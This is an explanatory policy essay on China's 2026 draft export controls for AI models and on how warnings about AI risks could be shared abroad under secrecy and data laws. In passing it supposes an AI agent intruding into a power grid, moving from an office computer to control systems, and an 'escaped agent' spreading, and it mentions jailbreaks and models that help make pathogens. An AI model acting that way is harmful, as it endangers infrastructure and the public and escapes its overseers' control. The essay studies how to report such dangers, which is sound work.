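On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies that are banned from export or need an export licence. The Ministry of Commerce published the draft as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), with comments open until 15 November. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which sets out the draft's annex item by item, reports that no final catalogue had appeared by 28 October. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* translates the July 2025 version, whose latest additions concerned battery manufacturing.

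One part has applied since 16 October. Exporters must register before they transfer a listed technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of the company that holds it. They must name the recipient, the country and the intended use. Registration is not a licence. Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian (2026) reported in *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing.

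The draft would restrict a large model if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 computing operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

TC260's Governance Framework and the scholars' draft law had both referred to such thresholds without giving a figure. According to Rong Zhihui's magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. The ministries have not named any models.

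China would completely ban the export of models that are trained on its "core data", the most sensitive data category, and then offered as a service. The same ban would cover high-performing agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, as Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also reported.

**Model weights.** The main text of the announcement does not mention weights. According to Xinhua, the commerce ministry's spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, which includes installing a restricted model on servers abroad. Installing a model there normally requires sending its weights, so the draft would control them in practice. Foreigners could still use the same model through an app or an API, the connection that lets other software send it requests.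 AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported the same distinction.

Weights that are already public are exempt. New open releases of restricted models would need only an automatic licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). This is lenient, given that officials justify the system partly by the danger of technology getting out of control (技术失控), because a developer could obtain a licence almost immediately to publish a model that criminals might then retrain.

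Neither the announcement nor the spokesperson's full answers mention evaluation results. A score or written conclusion does not normally transfer the technology it describes, so most results should fall outside the controls. Cyber tests are the likely exception. The draft would ban exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology for using AI to help find vulnerabilities. A laboratory could probably tell a foreign institute that a model writes code that changes to avoid detection, but sending the prompts, tools and sample code needed to repeat the test might count as exporting the banned technology.

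**Research exchange.** International standards work and joint research that uses overseas resources would both get automatic licences, which the ministry describes as "declare and export at once" (即报即出). The ministry also promises easier terms for the technology that WAICO members need for training, sharing and joint rule-making. A Chinese laboratory might therefore find it easier to send a restricted testing tool to Indonesia than to Germany. Foreign institutes could test a restricted model through its API without an export licence, but API access would not let them examine its internal workings.

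### Four kinds of risk information

The table ranks four examples from easiest to hardest to share. The ranking is an inference from the rules, since no Chinese authority appears to have published one.

| Information | Main obstacle | Who would probably decide | How freely it could travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published paper on AI deception | Review before publication | The authors' institution | Freely once public |
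| A jailbreak found in an American model | The 2021 vulnerability rules, if they apply | The finder, for a report to the developer | Freely to the developer, less so to others |
| Tests showing that a Chinese model can help make a pathogen | Possible status as a secret, intelligence or important data | The developer at first, then its regulator or state security | Uncertain |
| An account of an AI agent's intrusion into a power grid | Secrecy, critical infrastructure and data rules | The police, energy officials, the CAC and possibly state security | Only with approval, or with the details removed |

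In spring 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations, conference papers and other collections, citing the CAC's data export measures. A paper on an open website would have remained available, so researchers who want foreigners to see a warning should not publish it only in a Chinese subscription database.

A jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, is easier to share when the model is foreign, because it reveals little about Chinese infrastructure or technology. Sharing could be harder if a state laboratory found the jailbreak during work for the security services, because the services might want to keep using it.

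The pathogen tests are the most important of the four for preventing a catastrophe, and the rules are least clear about them. If a company has tested its own model, holds no government contract and has not been notified that the results are important data, it could argue that no rule stops it from warning the Singapore AI Safety Institute. A prosecutor could reply that the danger of a biological attack obviously concerns national security, and that the company should have known. The company gains little from sending the warning and risks a criminal case, so it would probably ask its regulator first, and the regulator's reply might itself be a work secret.

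For the power grid, the details that would help foreign defenders would often also help an attacker. An explanation of how the agent got from an office computer to the control system would show where the utility is weak. The addresses of the servers the agent used would reveal much less, and a foreign utility could block them within minutes.

### Ways to send a warning

The State Secrets Law allows some transfers of secrets abroad. Under Article 37, agencies handle these transfers according to state rules, so officials with the right approval could pass classified information to another government. The China-US incident channel would be an obvious route, since officials would decide what to share instead of an engineer. But the official on duty would need advance authority to release certain facts, or the alert would be delayed until the secrecy authorities met.

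Prior approval works better for planned research than for emergencies. A laboratory could get approval for a two-year exchange of test methods with Britain before it started, but an escaped agent would have spread long before a 45-day data assessment ended. The CAC could partly fix this by extending the emergency exemption to important data needed to prevent an attack and requiring a report to the authorities afterwards.

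An agreed template for a short first alert could be faster still. Secrecy officials would approve its fields once, and duty officers could then fill them in without seeking approval each time. CNCERT published something similar in January 2025, when it released reports on two cyberattacks that it attributed to American intelligence, one of them on a large energy and digital technology company. The reports left out the victims' names but gave the attackers' methods and some of the IP addresses they had used. They show that officials can describe an attack on a sensitive company without naming it, but they are weak evidence that officials would be as open about a fault in a Chinese model, because accusing Washington suited Beijing.

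Article 36 of the State Secrets Law limits the use of templates because it addresses the risk that data can become secret when combined. Ten notices about intrusions at ten utilities, each harmless on its own, might together reveal a weakness in the national grid. The secrecy authorities would therefore have to consider the whole series of notices when they approved a template.

China has a longer record of sharing health warnings. The binding International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. China reported a fatal human case of H3N8 bird flu in Guangdong in March 2023, after the Data Security Law took effect, and has continued to report human infections with H9N2 since the 2024 secrecy revision. Officials can evidently send sensitive warnings abroad when they have a clear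 duty to do so, a form to use and a recipient.

The same duty did not prevent a delay in January 2020. The Associated Press later found that government laboratories had decoded the new coronavirus's genome more than a week before China released it, while health officials barred laboratories from publishing without permission. Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published the sequence through an Australian colleague on 11 January, and the authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" the next day. China shared official sequences with the World Health Organization at about the same time.

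Zhang's decision also shows the advantage of open publication, which reaches every government at once. But open publication is better suited to a virus genome, which doctors need to make tests, than to instructions that let a model design a virus. Yuyuan Tantian argues that testing an open model costs far less than training it, so foreign researchers and governments can look for dangers themselves. If a Chinese model's weights are public, a warning that names the model and the type of danger might be enough, because the recipient could repeat the tests without receiving any restricted data.

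Other countries also keep such findings secret. American officials can classify information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure and weapons of mass destruction. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear weapon designs are secret even if a private person produces them. In 2024 the American nuclear security agency began testing, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's Claude would reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. The United States would therefore be unlikely to send China the full results of such a test either. The two governments would instead have to exchange conclusions that each could check for itself.
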